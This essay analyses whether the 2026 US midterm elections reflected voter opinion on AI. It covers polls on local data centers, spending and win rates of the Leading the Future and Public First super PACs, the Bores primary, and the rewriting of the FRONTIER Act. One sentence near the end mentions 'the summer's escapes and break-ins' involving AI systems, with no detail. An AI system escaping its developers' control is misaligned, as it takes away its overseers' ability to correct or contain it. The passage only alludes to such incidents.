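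Communities with a ballot measure aren't a random sample, because someone there had usually organised around a planned site. But opposition to data centers seems to extend beyond those places. In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

The measures are limited evidence about frontier safety because they all concerned land, power, money or local consent, not the models running in the data centers. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose local data centers, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. But the exit poll can't show whether distrust of AI led people to oppose data centers or the data centers led them to distrust AI.

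An August survey of 1,000 adults asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Its designers report in Talking Points Memo (2026) that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of those respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to the argument for frontier safety rules, but evidently only a minority gave this reason.

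### Did opposition to data centers change votes?

In the August survey, 48% of those who opposed a data center in their community planned to vote for the Democrat for the House, and 25% for the Republican. The researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them.

A gap like that would appear even if nobody's vote depended on data centers, because Democrats were more likely to oppose them. In the survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. An electorate of 400 Democrats, 400 Republicans and 200 independents would produce a tie if everyone voted for their own party and the independents split evenly. At the survey's rates, 304 of the Democrats, 208 of the Republicans and 134 of the independents would oppose data centers, and these opponents would favor the Democratic candidate by 57% to 43%.

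The researchers anticipated this and controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Opponents of data centers were still more likely to say they would vote Democratic. But two independents of the same age and ideology can differ in other ways that affect both answers. One may be angrier at President Trump, who had said Americans should do without data centers if they wanted to live in "squalor". Or one may have higher electricity bills and blame the party in power. People who had already decided to vote Democratic could also have adopted their candidate's view of data centers. The survey also measured voting intentions in August, and some respondents may have voted differently in November.

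The available voting data show little sign of mass switching over data centers. Most self-identified Republicans in the exit poll opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) cites an estimate that 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024. More Republicans than Democrats stayed home, so the issue could have reduced the Republican vote by discouraging the party's supporters, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

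The swing was also broad. By 5 November Democrats had gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers in 33 states, and Republicans had gained seats in none. That suggests a national cause, such as the president's 38% approval rating. If data centers had a separate effect, the swing should be larger in places where companies planned to build them than in similar places nearby. Precinct results would allow that comparison.

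The Texas governor's race shows how hard it is to tell from a single result whether AI swayed voters. Governor Greg Abbott had called his state the future center of AI development, then announced a halt to new data-center permits as opposition grew. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium on data-center construction. Voters may have punished Abbott for his earlier position or disbelieved his new one, or they may have been voting against his party whatever he said about AI. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks an earlier and stronger change might have helped Abbott but, given the margin, would not say it would have saved him.

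### Two networks with money from the AI industry

The two super PAC networks focused on candidates' positions on AI regulation itself. Leading the Future, backed by technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants a single, light national framework, while Public First, backed partly by Anthropic, wants stricter oversight. According to Bloomberg, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million.

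Voters often couldn't tell that AI was the reason for an advertisement. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes how Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which in 2024 had talked about whatever moved voters and didn't mention cryptocurrency. In Texas, Leading the Future spent nearly $750,000 on advertisements that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Gober's website listed American dominance in AI among his top priorities, but people who had seen only the advertisements weren't judging him on that.

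Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won by the time of Bloomberg's count, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, and ten (59%) won. These results look like a clear victory for the side that wants lighter rules.

A win rate depends heavily on which races a group enters. In a hypothetical election, one fund supports mostly safe candidates and has no effect on any race. Another supports mostly candidates in difficult races and raises their chances of winning from 40% to 55%.

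| | Fund in safe seats | Fund in close races |
|---|---|---|
| Safe candidates, each 95% likely to win anyway | 40 | 2 |
| Candidates in uncertain races | 8, each with a 50% chance | 15, each with a 40% chance |
| Expected wins without the fund | 42 of 48 | 7.9 of 17 |
| Expected wins with the fund | 42 of 48 (88%) | 10.2 of 17 (60%) |
| Results the fund changed | None | About two |

The real networks may have had different effects from these invented ones. But Bloomberg reports that Leading the Future supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, say much the same of the candidates it supported in the general election. They add that both networks spent heavily in primaries but mostly stayed out of general elections. Estimating what either network achieved would require forecasts for each race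 from before it spent any money there.

Spending in a safe seat may buy a hearing from someone who is sure to be in Congress, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship after endorsing state AI regulation. Both men count as successes for the network in a tally of winners.

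Leading the Future's most visible failure was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The group and a closely linked one spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost. Most of that money arrived in the final weeks, when she was already in trouble, so her defeat doesn't show that the support hurt her. Brad Carson, who leads Public First with a former Republican congressman, said her loss showed that being in favor of data centers "can't help you". But her opponent, Annie Andrews, had campaigned on issues including protecting children online and phone-free schools, and Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

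### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The race was a better test of the two networks than their win rates, because both fought over the same seat, the voters all belonged to one party, and Bores had written one of the country's few frontier safety laws.

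Miller and colleagues describe him as "buried" by the technology industry's money, but the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him, so the amount spent can't by itself explain his loss. The ads against him may have been more persuasive than the ads for him, or he may have been losing before either network got involved. A poll from before the first ads would help distinguish these explanations.

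The vote against Bores does not necessarily mean that voters rejected his AI law, the RAISE Act, since a Democrat could have supported the law but opposed him over immigration. Leading the Future's early advertisements and mailings attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores called the claims false and said he had left because of that work.

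Other legislators may still treat the result as a warning, even if voters did not intend one. Doug Calidas, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in February that members of both parties were scared of facing an AI version of Fairshake. After June, they could point to a colleague who had written a safety law and lost. The attack also hurt Leading the Future by mobilising supporters of AI safety and contributing to the employee pressure that preceded Brockman's withdrawal. In October another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

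In November, two more candidates who had written state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Manny Rutinel of Colorado made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign, though the law he is known for, Colorado's AI Act, wasn't about frontier models. Scott Wiener's win is more relevant because he wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, which did cover frontier models, but his San Francisco district would have elected almost any Democrat. The two wins show that writing an AI law doesn't have to end a political career, but not how many votes it brings in.

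### What people said the result meant

Most of those who interpreted the election in public had something to gain from their interpretation.

| Reader | Reading of the result | What the reader stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus | An "early tremor" of a much larger political upheaval over AI | Support for his own bill to ban superintelligence |
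| Senator Ed Markey, Democrat | Technology executives should expect a great many subpoenas | Backing for hearings that his party will control |
| Brad Carson, Public First | A "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation | Evidence for donors that $63 million was well spent |
| Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future | No AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate | Continued influence for a network with some expensive losses |
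| Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI | Data centers stood for lost jobs, energy prices and the power of technology companies | Wider support for AI rules, including from Republicans |
| Cato Institute | AI was "maybe" a factor in how people voted | A weaker case for the regulation it generally opposes |

The Cato Institute's cautious answer fits the evidence on salience best. The answer also suits Cato's preference for light regulation, but it rests on polls that anyone can check. Casar and Carson have good evidence that voters dislike data centers, but much weaker evidence that this dislike amounts to support for a broader program of AI rules.

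Hunt made a claim about legislative will and avoided saying what voters wanted. His claim is right for most bills, whatever the public thinks. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that legislators will be far more afraid of going against voters than of the industry's spending. Because that prediction is about legislators' beliefs, it could come true even if few voters had changed their votes.

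People outside the campaigns disagreed just as sharply. Aidan Yao, of the investment firm Amundi, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called that sort of reading "wish-casting" and said the vote was about Trump and the economy. The exit poll supports Kovacevich's view of the main cause, because about six in ten voters said Trump was a factor in their House vote and far more named the cost of living than AI.

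Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist whose firm works for technology companies, said her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. The remark is more credible than it would be from a Democrat, because she had little reason to exaggerate a failure on her own side. It is still her judgment about why voters behaved as they did, and she cited no poll that tested the message.

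### From the result to Congress

The clearest change to a frontier safety bill came in November, when Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

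Trahan may have concluded from the election that voters wanted stricter rules, but she would have had good reason to rewrite the bill even if her view of voters hadn't changed. The limits on state laws had helped attract Republicans, whose votes she needed while they ran the House. In January, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

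A change of party control can let a bill pass that would otherwise have failed, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 90% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans would vote for a bill that leaves stricter state laws standing. In a House with 215 Democrats and 220 Republicans, as the 2024 election produced, the bill would get about 216 votes and fail by two. With 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans, the same percentages would give it about 250. Someone who saw only the totals might think that 34 members had been persuaded.

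Democrats still have reasons to bargain despite controlling both chambers. Even if all 56 Senate Democrats backed the rewrite, it would normally need four Republicans to reach a final vote. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. There is little sign that the result changed his mind, since within days he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers abroad. Trahan's new version may therefore be an opening offer that leaves room to restore some of the old limits on states later as a concession.

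The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is harder to attribute to the change of control. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran. More than two dozen members joined in November, while Republicans still held the House. The caucus plans to help write bills and to quickly find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. The second task suggests the summer's escapes and break-ins mattered at least as much as the election. Joining also commits members to little, because a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or bring a bill to a vote.

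The promised investigations depend much more directly on which party controls the chamber, because a committee chair can compel an AI company to produce documents, while a senator in the minority can only demand them. Markey talked about subpoenas on election night, before anyone had studied why people voted as they did. Democrats' plans include investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They also include investigating Nvidia and the sale of its chips to China, for which a scandal that broke days before the election gave Democrats a separate reason.

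Competition among Democrats is also affecting the plans. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Their opposition does not necessarily mean they doubt that voters want action on AI.

On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that includes a provision to protect ratepayers from the costs of data centers. The senators were the same as before the election, so a change of control can't explain the margin. However, a bipartisan group had introduced the bill in September, and there is no earlier vote to show how many senators changed their positions. Crowell & Moring lists this bill under data centers and the FRONTIER Act under frontier models, and a senator could easily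 support one and oppose the other.

The votes of members who serve in both the old Congress and the new one will be the best evidence of whether beliefs changed. If Republicans who wanted to override state safety laws in the summer of 2026 vote to keep them in 2027, the new majority can't fully explain the shift, though another incident could. If only new members vote differently, the election will have changed who decides but left returning members' views of the public much the same.
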